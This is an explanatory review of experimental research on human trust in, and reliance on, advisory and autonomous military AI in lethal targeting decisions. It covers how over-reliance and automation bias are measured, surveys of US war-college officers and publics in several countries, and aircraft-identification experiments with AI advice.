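# Human trust in autonomous and advisory military AI: what experiments have found about human oversight of lethal decisions

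## What the experiments compare and how they measure trust

Militaries use two main forms of artificial intelligence in decisions about lethal force. Advisory AI, or a decision-support system, gives a recommendation that a human accepts or rejects. An autonomous system, once someone activates it, selects and carries out an action without further human approval. Most policies for both forms rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. In debates on autonomous weapons, that expectation has become a standard called meaningful human control, which requires humans to understand, direct and answer for uses of force.

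Whether people can oversee lethal decisions is partly an empirical question. Psychologists and engineers have measured for decades how pilots, doctors and students treat a machine's output, and political scientists have recently asked military officers and the public similar questions. Their results are hard to compare without knowing who had the authority to act in each study and what the researchers counted as trust.

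### One strike under three arrangements

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck near a front line, and software classifies the truck as part of a rocket-launching crew. With a human in the loop, the software recommends a strike to an officer, and the weapon fires only if the officer approves. With a human on the loop, the software announces the strike and starts a countdown, and the weapon fires unless the officer stops it. With the human out of the loop, someone switched the system on earlier, perhaps with limits on where and when it can fire, and no one is involved in this particular strike.

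The image, the classifier and its error rate are the same each time, but the effect of the officer's silence changes. If the officer says nothing, the truck is spared when the strike needs approval and destroyed when the officer has only a veto. When the system runs alone, the officer's silence makes no difference.

Advisory AI keeps the human in the loop, while "autonomous system" covers the other two arrangements. US policy makes roughly the same distinction. The Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons under an operator's supervision in its definition of autonomous weapons (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which fall outside that definition.

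Researchers use terms for human oversight less consistently. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, a survey experiment with officers at two US war colleges, Lushenko (2026) uses "human on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations and "human off the loop" for systems that run without oversight. According to an article in Just Security, writers routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The safest way to classify a study is by what happens in it when the human does nothing, whatever label it uses.

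### Stages and degrees of automation

A machine can have authority over the final act, but it can also take over earlier work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation at each stage can range from none to complete.

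For choosing and carrying out an action, they used a ten-step scale from the 1970s. At step 1 the machine gives no help. It then offers a full set of options (step 2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4). At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From step 7 upwards it acts by itself, and these steps differ only in how much it tells the human afterwards. The officer who approves the strike on the truck is at step 5, and the officer with the countdown is at step 6. Although the two steps are adjacent, the machine does not act at step 5 if the officer fails to respond, whereas at step 6 it does.

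The stages matter because a person can have full authority over the last one but very little over the earlier ones. If software steered the drone's camera, classified the truck and ranked it above other targets, the officer who approves the strike is judging information that the software has already selected and interpreted. Two studies can therefore both place a human in the loop but differ greatly in how much independent evidence that person has. People also over-rely more on aids that recommend a specific action than on aids that only support analysis, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

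The model has held up well as a description of what a machine does, but it is weaker at predicting what people do. In reply to a critique of such models by the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and urged researchers to move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real control rooms. The step on the scale therefore identifies which arrangement an experiment tested, but the effect on people still has to be measured.

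### Trust, reliance and support

Researchers in this literature use "trust" to mean three different things. Stated trust is how far people say on a questionnaire that they would rely on a system. Researchers measure reliance, or deference, by whether people follow the system's output. Support is whether people approve of a system being used, often by someone else.

Definitions of trust in a machine usually leave out goodwill, which a classifier does not have. In *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) treat trust as a positive expectation about the system's performance. They add that most definitions also involve vulnerability, so trust requires that something could go wrong. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably, which combines a belief with a choice. The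 officers in Lushenko's study answered survey questions and did not use a system, so the study measured stated trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable, from reliance, which is acting on advice. It cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about its source.

Someone can score low on trust and high on reliance because they have no alternative or no time. Institutions can also make reliance the safer choice for the individual. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools reduced their professional risk if a decision went wrong. A military lawyer or targeting officer could easily be in the same position.

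People can also trust a system without relying on it. An officer may think highly of a classifier and still overrule it about a truck that the officer has watched all morning. Another officer may trust the system because it always agrees with the officer's own view, so the trust has never changed a decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give this as a reason why trust ratings cannot replace measurements of behaviour.

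Self-reported reliance on an AI system only partly predicts how often people follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-report accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Support also differs from trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, asked 1,008 US adults to rate both their support for and their trust in hypothetical AI systems, including armed drones. Support exceeded trust in every domain, which the researchers call a trust paradox. The gap was very consistent but only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so "paradox" is a strong word for it. They propose that people support systems they do not quite trust because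 they fear missing out, think the benefits outweigh the risks, see an efficient substitute for human work or expect later versions to be safer. They tested these explanations mainly on social media moderation, so the explanations remain conjectures for weapons.

### How to count deference

Most researchers aim for calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its accuracy in the task warrants. High trust and high reliance are therefore not faults in themselves. To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to separate the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong.

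The advice can be right or wrong, and the human can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are successes. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, a form of automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's output even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

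The table does not distinguish reliance from agreement, however. If the officer already thought that the truck was hostile and the machine also labels it hostile, the officer's final answer matches the machine's whether or not the machine had any influence. Only trials in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer can show deference, so von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude trials in which the two match. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also starts from the prediction the person makes before seeing the advice.

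In an invented example, an officer classifies each of 100 vehicles as hostile or harmless, then sees the machine's answer and may revise their own. The machine is right on 80 vehicles, and the officer's first answers are right on 70. The officer's first answer differs from the machine's on 30 vehicles, which divide as follows.

| | Officer switches to the machine's answer | Officer keeps the first answer |
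|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong (20 trials) | 15 (correct reliance) | 5 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong, first answer right (10 trials) | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 (correct self-reliance) |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the officer adopted after first answering correctly, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that the officer rejected after first answering incorrectly, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. Many studies report the complements of these rates, called relative self-reliance (here 0.4) and relative AI reliance (here 0.75). A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

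Other denominators give very different figures for the same conduct. The six harmful switches are 6% of all 100 trials but 20% of the 30 disagreements, the denominator in a formula that Raees and Papangelis list. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two other measures that don't depend on whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the machine's, is 91% for this officer, who keeps the first answer whenever the machine agrees with it. The switch fraction, the share of disagreements that end in a switch, is 70%. Some authors instead compute a switching rate over all decisions, which would be 21% here.

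The same problem arises with real experts. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. The experts gave up their own assessment for the machine's in 67 cases, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse. The reported rate of automation bias is 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. A measure of deference would divide the 38 by only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong. That rate cannot be lower than 7%, and it may be much higher.

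Scores that pool right and wrong advice also hide how often people correct wrong advice, which is the measure that matters for overseeing weapons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

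The number of machine errors that get through also matters for the people in the trucks. The hypothetical officer let through 16 out of 20. In six of those cases, the officer deferred to the machine. In the other ten, the officer had already made the same mistake unaided, so distrusting the machine would have helped only if it led the officer to look at the evidence again.

### Weak and strong automation bias

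Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a wrong recommendation without looking for evidence against it. In the strong form, the person finds such evidence and follows the recommendation anyway. Suppose a system recommends a strike on a truck, and the morning's footage shows the truck delivering water. An officer who approves the strike without opening the footage displays the weak form. An officer who watches the footage, believes that the truck carries water and still approves the strike because the system has been right all week displays the strong form.

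The distinction rests on two explanations of why automation bias occurs. The first is that people save effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of doing their own search. This explanation covers errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alarm sounded. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two types of error to analyze military and civilian accidents. The competing explanation is overtrust, in which people believe the machine is more capable than it is. Unlike people taking the shortcut, who don't check for contrary evidence, people who overtrust the machine may examine that evidence carefully and still trust the machine.

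Both forms have some experimental support. In a simulated prescribing task with 120 final-year medical students, wrong advice increased errors, and the students who made these errors had checked less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues point to a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had already judged the stranger very likely to defect, 6% went against that judgment and cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when an AI recommended cooperating.

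A sceptic can reply that deferring is rational for people who doubt their own judgement when the machine has a better record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on the machine's abilities, not on the user's confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who defers to a scoring system while knowing that its data contain few applicants of the kind in question.

A high over-reliance rate does not prove poor judgement when the machine is more accurate than the person on average. In the example with 100 vehicles, the officer looks biased and gets 79 answers right. An officer who always followed the machine would have got 80 right, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Strong automation bias is clearest when the person had a specific reason to doubt a recommendation but disregarded that reason.

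Jovchevski and colleagues also count a person as biased only if someone in that role could have found the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. By this definition, a person with a few seconds per target and no means of checking is not biased. The researchers would look for the fault in how the organisation uses the system.

A study's design partly determines which form researchers can detect. Asking participants for a first answer makes them all examine the case before they see the advice, so this design suits the strong form but tends to suppress the weak one. Showing the case and advice together, as many operational screens do, allows the weak form to occur but provides no first answer for comparison, so researchers need a control group without advice or a log of what each participant opened. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used designs with a first answer.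 Techniques that force people to think before accepting advice were among the few that improved reliance in the same review. Because asking for a first answer also makes people think, laboratory rates may understate how often people would simply click "approve". Nearly all the participants were also lay people, working on tasks such as judging hotel reviews or identifying birds.

### Why the predictions conflict

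People might defer more to a machine that only advises, because an officer who must approve each strike still feels in charge and may see little reason to be suspicious of a recommendation they can refuse. Checking the recommendation also takes effort, while agreeing takes one click. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against its likely benefit and over-rely less when a right answer is worth a lot, which suggests that the stakes of a strike should make officers careful. But they also report that people rely on advice more as a task gets harder and their own expertise runs out, and identifying a vehicle from blurred footage is hard.

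People can also come to distrust an AI that advises them. An officer who approves each strike sees the AI's individual mistakes, and algorithm aversion is strongest in people who have seen an algorithm err. Rejecting a recommendation has few consequences for the officer unless a real launcher escapes and a superior asks why.

When a machine can act by itself, people may say they trust it less yet rely on it more. If trust means accepting vulnerability, people should report less of it when they cannot intervene, because misplaced trust can do more harm. Kreps and colleagues found lower trust in fully autonomous systems than in manual ones. But reliance may increase when an officer has only a veto, because the machine's choice is the default. If the officer does not respond, whether from hesitation, distraction or doubt, the strike goes ahead under a veto but not when approval is required.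 The same inattentive person would therefore look deferential in a veto experiment and cautious in an approval experiment.

Knowing that the system will strike unless they veto it might instead make people more watchful. Lushenko warns of users so sceptical that they constantly intervene and lose the benefit of the machine. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on workload, the length of the countdown and whether the organisation blames people for a wrong veto or for a wrong strike.

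A person can have little trust in a weapon and still rely on it heavily, so a survey and a simulator study that seem to contradict each other may both be right. A fair comparison between requiring a human to approve each strike and letting a human veto it would keep the machine's accuracy and the cases the same, and count how many wrong strikes the human let through. When the human is out of the loop, nobody responds to individual outputs, so researchers cannot make this count. They can only observe whether people choose to switch the system on, or ask them how they feel about it.

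## Survey experiments that vary how much authority the AI has

Most of the evidence on stated trust in military AI comes from surveys in which political scientists describe a weapon, vary the wording about who controls it, and compare participants' ratings. When they assign the descriptions at random, they can attribute differences in ratings to the wording rather than to differences between the groups of participants. The method is well suited to testing whether people trust a system more when it advises or when it acts alone. But participants read only a phrase or two about who controls the weapon, while an officer on duty would have a screen, a procedure and a deadline.

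### Officers' trust in shared and full autonomy

Lushenko's experiment surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the participants most like the people who would command such weapons. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. In October 2023, they read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an adversary of similar strength. They rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

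The experiment had a conjoint design, in which a computer draws every feature of each description at random. Nine features of the technology varied: where it operated, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated nine descriptions. Because the other eight features vary independently of autonomy, their influence averages out. Lushenko could therefore compare the average rating of all fully autonomous systems with the average for systems under partial human control.

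Trust averaged 0.68 for "mixed-initiative" systems, which keep a degree of human control, and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The 95% confidence intervals (0.65 to 0.71 and 0.56 to 0.62) do not overlap. On the original five-point scale, the averages are about 3.7 and 3.4, both above the midpoint, which fits poorly with Lushenko's emphasis on the officers' scepticism.

More human authority did not always increase trust. The officers trusted manually operated AI less than mixed-initiative systems but more than fully autonomous ones. They may doubt a human working alone as well as a machine working alone, or see little point in an AI that a person must operate by hand. The ratings are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

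The term "mixed-initiative" also doesn't specify what happens if the human does nothing. One officer may have pictured a system that waits for approval, and another may have pictured one that fires unless someone stops it. The result therefore shows that officers prefer some human involvement to none, but not whether they trust a machine that needs approval more than one that a human can veto.

Lushenko also estimated how much average trust differed when one feature changed from its reference level while the others varied. Trust was measured as a rating, so these effects are differences in the average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust.

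| Change in the description | Change in trust (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Mixed-initiative to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Fewest to most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

By these figures, greater precision roughly makes up for the loss of human control. If the two effects simply add up, a fully autonomous system with maximum precision would score slightly higher than a mixed-initiative system with moderate precision. At least one officer seems to have reasoned this way, wanting accuracy above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Others rejected this trade-off, including one who wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was, and another who wrote that AI should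 not make the final decision to go ahead.

Civilian deaths had more than three times the effect of autonomy, but the comparison depends on the levels that Lushenko chose. Autonomy changed by one category, while deaths rose from 0–2 to a number that one respondent put at 1,000 to 2,000. A narrower range of deaths would have produced a smaller effect. Even at the highest number of deaths, average trust was 0.47, just below the midpoint, so the finding is still informative about how officers weigh a weapon's features.

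For strikes, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12, compared with 0.09 across all purposes. Mixed-initiative strikes are the reference case in Lushenko's model, so the 0.12 is most likely the whole difference in trust between mixed-initiative and fully autonomous strikes. If so, autonomy lowers officers' trust about a third more for strikes than across all purposes, a modest difference given how sharply policy debates separate lethal from non-lethal uses. If the 0.12 is instead added to the general penalty, the total drop for strikes is about 0.2.

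The sample was small. Nearly 100 officers produced just over 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Nine ratings from one person are not independent, and Lushenko's statistical model allows for this. The officers answered consistently, with 87% agreement when they saw the same scenario twice. But they were a convenience sample, so the averages describe officers at two colleges in one autumn and may not hold for the US military as a whole.

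Younger people training to be officers may be less cautious. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

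The two accounts of the officers' survey differ on what it measured. The earlier account presents the results as trust in AI on the battlefield, while the 2026 article is about "strategic-level decision-making", such as whether to escalate a crisis. The survey's scenario describes army forces using a technology in combat, with casualties and a mission. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably draw on the same considerations at every level of war, and suggests that scholars who disagree rewrite the scenario around strategic decisions. Until someone does, the results are better evidence about battlefield systems than about strategic decisions.

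### Support without trust

Another Lushenko experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), gives a reason to doubt that trust carries over from one level of war to another. In the same month and at the same colleges, Lushenko assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI that worked at either the tactical or the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the level nor the kind of oversight.

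At the strategic level, trust was 18.8% below the baseline when a machine had oversight and 10.5% below it when humans did. Since trust was below the baseline even with human oversight, officers seem to object to AI in strategic decisions partly because of the decisions themselves.

Officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, about 6.5% more than the baseline, and their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. Kreps and colleagues found the same pattern in the general public and called it a trust paradox. Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences, because US Army and Navy plans for future combat already depend on it. Officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to follow also reported more trust, so fear of falling behind may affect both support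 and trust.

Officers' support for "machine oversight," however, is weak evidence that they would accept a weapon that fires without approval. At the tactical level, the category covers arrangements in which machines direct human soldiers, from foot patrols to formations of fighter jets. An officer might welcome software that coordinates a patrol but reject software that chooses whom the patrol shoots.

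The gap between support and trust matters for oversight because approval of a weapon programme is weak evidence of how its operators will treat its output. An officer who supports a system for institutional reasons might check every recommendation, or might follow them all because the institution evidently wants the system used.

### Trust in the machine or in the person beside it

A description of an advisory system includes both the software and the person it advises. If participants trust this system more than an autonomous one, researchers cannot tell from a single question about trust whether participants think the software performs better when it advises or expect the person to catch its mistakes.

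Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying control from fully human to fully machine. They distinguished trust in a system's reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. The level of autonomy had little effect on trust in reliability, but interpersonal trust fell as autonomy increased.

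Given this result, some of the 0.09 penalty for full autonomy in the war-college experiment could reflect the loss of a human whom the officers could trust as a colleague, rather than a belief that the software makes more mistakes. Lushenko defines trust as an expectation of reliable performance, but the officers answered a single question about how far they trusted a technology. Officers and civilians may also simply differ. To find out, researchers would have to ask officers about reliability and interpersonal trust separately.

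Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed a drone operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone was more autonomous. *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a student thesis at the University of Houston, reports that people tended to blame the human whatever the level of automation. Both findings can be true if people blame an operator less for an autonomous drone's mistake but still more than they blame anyone else. Neither finding shows whether operators themselves feel less responsible, which other experiments have tested.

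Biester's student thesis at the University of Twente, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025), made the most direct comparison between advice and autonomy. Biester randomly assigned young adults to read about an AI that either gave recommendations to a human commander or engaged a target independently. After scenarios that showed the system in action, they completed the Trust in Automation Scale questionnaire. Participants trusted the decision-support tool significantly more than the autonomous system. Those who knew more about the military reported more trust, but knowledge of AI made no difference.

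The contrast is cleaner than Lushenko's because one system recommends and the other acts. But one student experiment with a single age group adds little evidence. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it can still be small. The thesis also doesn't settle how the commander's role affects trust, because the participants who trusted the tool more had read about a human who could reject its advice. The thesis is useful mainly because its result agrees with the war-college result despite a different population and measure of trust.

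### Which uses the public accepts

Researchers have surveyed far larger samples about their support for military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Each person rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The averages for four of the countries show the general pattern.

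| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
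| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system received the least support in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale (the article gives the midpoint as 3.5). Support fell from the fifth use to the sixth by 0.65 points in Germany and 0.52 in the United States, but only 0.22 in Taiwan. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries; the rest was among people in the same country.

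Jungherr and colleagues present the six uses as a grid, with three degrees of automation for non-lethal tasks and three for lethal ones. But the lethal tasks differ in more than automation. Identifying targets for a future air strike is planning, suggesting attacks during combat is more urgent, and destroying enemy units is the killing itself. Respondents who object more as a task gets closer to violence would show the same decline in support as respondents who care only about human control.

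Jungherr and colleagues classify the strike-planning item as decision support and the combat item as human in the loop. In both, the AI only advises and a person decides, so a transfer of authority to the AI cannot explain the slightly lower support for the combat item. Among the lethal uses, only the last involves a machine that acts by itself.

That last item describes a *defence* system, which probably raises its score. People may picture an interceptor that protects a base, while campaigners against autonomous weapons are thinking of machines that hunt people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive version would have met more principled opposition. Since even the defensive version came last, an offensive one probably would too, but the averages may overstate how readily people would accept an autonomous attack.

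When asked in the abstract, the same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Agreement averaged 6.05 out of 7 in the US and above 6 in each of the European countries. Yet average ratings of a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention were at or above the midpoint in nearly every country. Spanish respondents, for example, averaged 6.09 on the principle and 4.87 on the machine. Some respondents may have thought of enemy units as vehicles, not people. Others may sincerely hold the principle but drop it when a case looks defensive.

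People had stronger opinions on the principle than on any specific weapon, and many had no view on the autonomous defence system. In France, 904 of 1,000 respondents answered the question about the principle, but only 674 rated the system. In the United States, the figures were 928 and 779.

General attitudes to AI predicted support for military AI better than principled opposition to autonomous weapons did. Support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society, which included items on economic growth and on helping governments manage crises, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness. Opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with average support across all six uses. It did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but the association between perceived benefits and support for that system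 was about four times as strong.

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their own country needs to have, or that high risk ratings partly reflect a belief that AI is important. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers on every scale. The researchers excluded careless respondents, which would make this less likely but not rule it out.

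### Moral objections and error rates

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite public opposition, referring to the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". In earlier surveys for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents across several countries opposed such weapons. But if people object mainly because they expect the machine to make mistakes, they could come to accept a more accurate one.

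Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) surveyed 999 US adults for *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander had to strike a suspected training camp in a village. They chose between a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot decides what to hit, and an autonomous drone, which decides by itself once activated. The researchers varied what participants learned about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

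Only 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone when they had no information about risk. Telling participants that the two drones were equally risky roughly doubled the odds of choosing it (the share who chose it divided by the share who did not). When the autonomous drone was modestly safer, the odds were about ten times those in the equal-risk group. A larger safety advantage made no significant further difference. Taken at face value, these ratios correspond to roughly 13% support at equal risk, 60% with a modest advantage and 65% with a large one.

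A modest difference in stated risk therefore raised support for the machine from a tiny minority to a majority. If the estimate of 65% is about right, though, around a third of participants still preferred the human pilot after learning that the pilot was considerably more likely to hit civilians. This is algorithm aversion, although these participants might reply that reliability is not the only thing that matters when a machine decides whom to kill.

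A separate survey of 300 people helps to explain the 7%. Respondents estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to prefer it. But those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so expected errors explain only part of the aversion to autonomous drones.

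These estimates appear to conflict with the finding by Zwald and colleagues that autonomy barely affects trust in reliability. The question format may explain the discrepancy. Asking people to estimate two risks side by side encourages them to look for a difference, while asking about one system's reliability doesn't draw their attention to the alternative. Believing that a drone will often mistake civilians for insurgents is also narrower than distrusting its reliability in general, since a machine can work exactly as designed and still identify people badly.

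Rosendorf and colleagues found less evidence for two other explanations of the aversion, concerns about accountability and about human dignity. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not raise support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for such a drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. To test the dignity explanation, the researchers surveyed the original participants again a month later and asked, among other things, about a machine that executes prisoners. They found only limited evidence that people with stronger concerns about dignity were more opposed.

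The experiment compares an autonomous drone with one flown by a human pilot, and it has no condition in which an AI advises the pilot. It therefore measures how far people accept a machine in place of a human, and a preference for the pilot is not evidence of trust in advisory AI. A pilot advised by AI might make fewer mistakes than either drone, or might repeat the software's mistakes.

Two later projects tested whether the sensitivity to error rates holds more widely. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The team also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because the terrorist targets in the Nigerian scenario might have inflated support. The enemy's identity had no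 significant effect, and information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Overall support was higher in China, which fits the nine-country survey, where the average across the six uses was 5.39 for Chinese respondents and 4.61 for British respondents.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, question the assumption that an objection must be either moral or dependent on results. They classify attitudes by whether people hold them as moral convictions and whether the concern is with what the weapon inherently is or with what it does. In two US surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

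The distinction matters because a moral conviction can lead someone to support or oppose letting software decide on strikes. Suppose two people both object on moral grounds to software deciding whether to strike a truck. One believes that no machine should ever make that decision, so a lower error rate gives this person no reason to change. The other objects because the software might kill a driver who is delivering water. If there is good evidence that the software makes fewer such mistakes than a human does, this person has a moral reason to support it. A poll that records both as opponents on moral grounds would overstate how stable the opposition is.

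The error rates in these experiments are also easier to believe than those the public would hear about real weapons, because participants read a risk figure as a fact about the scenario. If a government announced the same figure for a real weapon, people would ask who had tested it, against which targets and in what terrain. The shift from 7% to a majority shows what people say they would accept if they believed the numbers, and real support would probably move less.

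### From a rating to a decision

People's stated preference for human involvement depends on what they believe the human will do. In the Nigerian scenario, many participants said they chose the remote-controlled drone because a person could better tell civilians from insurgents. The war-college officers may likewise have trusted mixed-initiative systems more because they assumed the human would do their part. If the supervising officer in fact approves whatever appears on the screen, a supervised system would still get a higher questionnaire score than it deserves.

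People who rate their trust in an AI equally can also act in opposite ways. These surveys could not have detected this because none of them gave participants a recommendation to accept or reject. They therefore could not measure how often people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's advice, or how many wrong strikes they let through.

Surveys also give respondents information that an officer on duty lacks. A conjoint description states a system's precision and the number of civilians it killed. An officer looking at a truck doesn't know whether the system has classified it correctly, and has to judge from the image and past experience with the system in the time available. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the strain of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep, or show how trust changes over time. That change could be considerable, because other research finds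 that high initial trust in AI declines as people see it fail.

Most respondents were judging weapons that someone else would operate. Citizens who prefer a human in the loop don't have to check each target themselves, and officers surveyed at a war college don't have a queue of recommendations waiting. Under that workload, the same people might rely heavily on a machine they say they distrust. Measuring this requires an experiment in which some of the machine's recommendations are wrong and participants have to decide whether to follow each one.

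## Target-identification experiments with AI advice

In experiments with simulated military targets, participants classify a target as friend or enemy, receive advice that is sometimes wrong, and then keep or change their first answer.

In all three projects described here, the AI only advises a human in the loop, and the participant's first answer stands if they ignore the advice. None of the projects compares this arrangement with a machine that acts alone or one that fires unless someone vetoes the strike. The experiments therefore measure how far people defer to advice, but not whether they would defer more to an autonomous system.

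The best-known results of these experiments seem to contradict each other. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials. In a drone-strike simulation, students reversed their own answers in 58.3% of cases when a robot disagreed with them. The experiments used different people and tasks, and the researchers also calculated their percentages from different totals.

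### Friendly and enemy aircraft in nine countries

The aircraft task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part or all of a feature was hidden.

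After answering, respondents read that a team member had identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still going through it, and whether its identification was correct. In a control condition, respondents received no advice and could not revise their answer.

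Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the adviser was well tested, but the difference was under two percentage points in the statistical model. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but among advisers still in testing, the AI persuaded people more often than the human did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an unfinished algorithm to be better than an analyst who is still learning.

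People who had done well in practice relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score switched answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those with no correct practice answers. Respondents whose trust in AI was above the median were considerably more likely to switch if the algorithm was described as well tested, but the description made little difference to those below the median.

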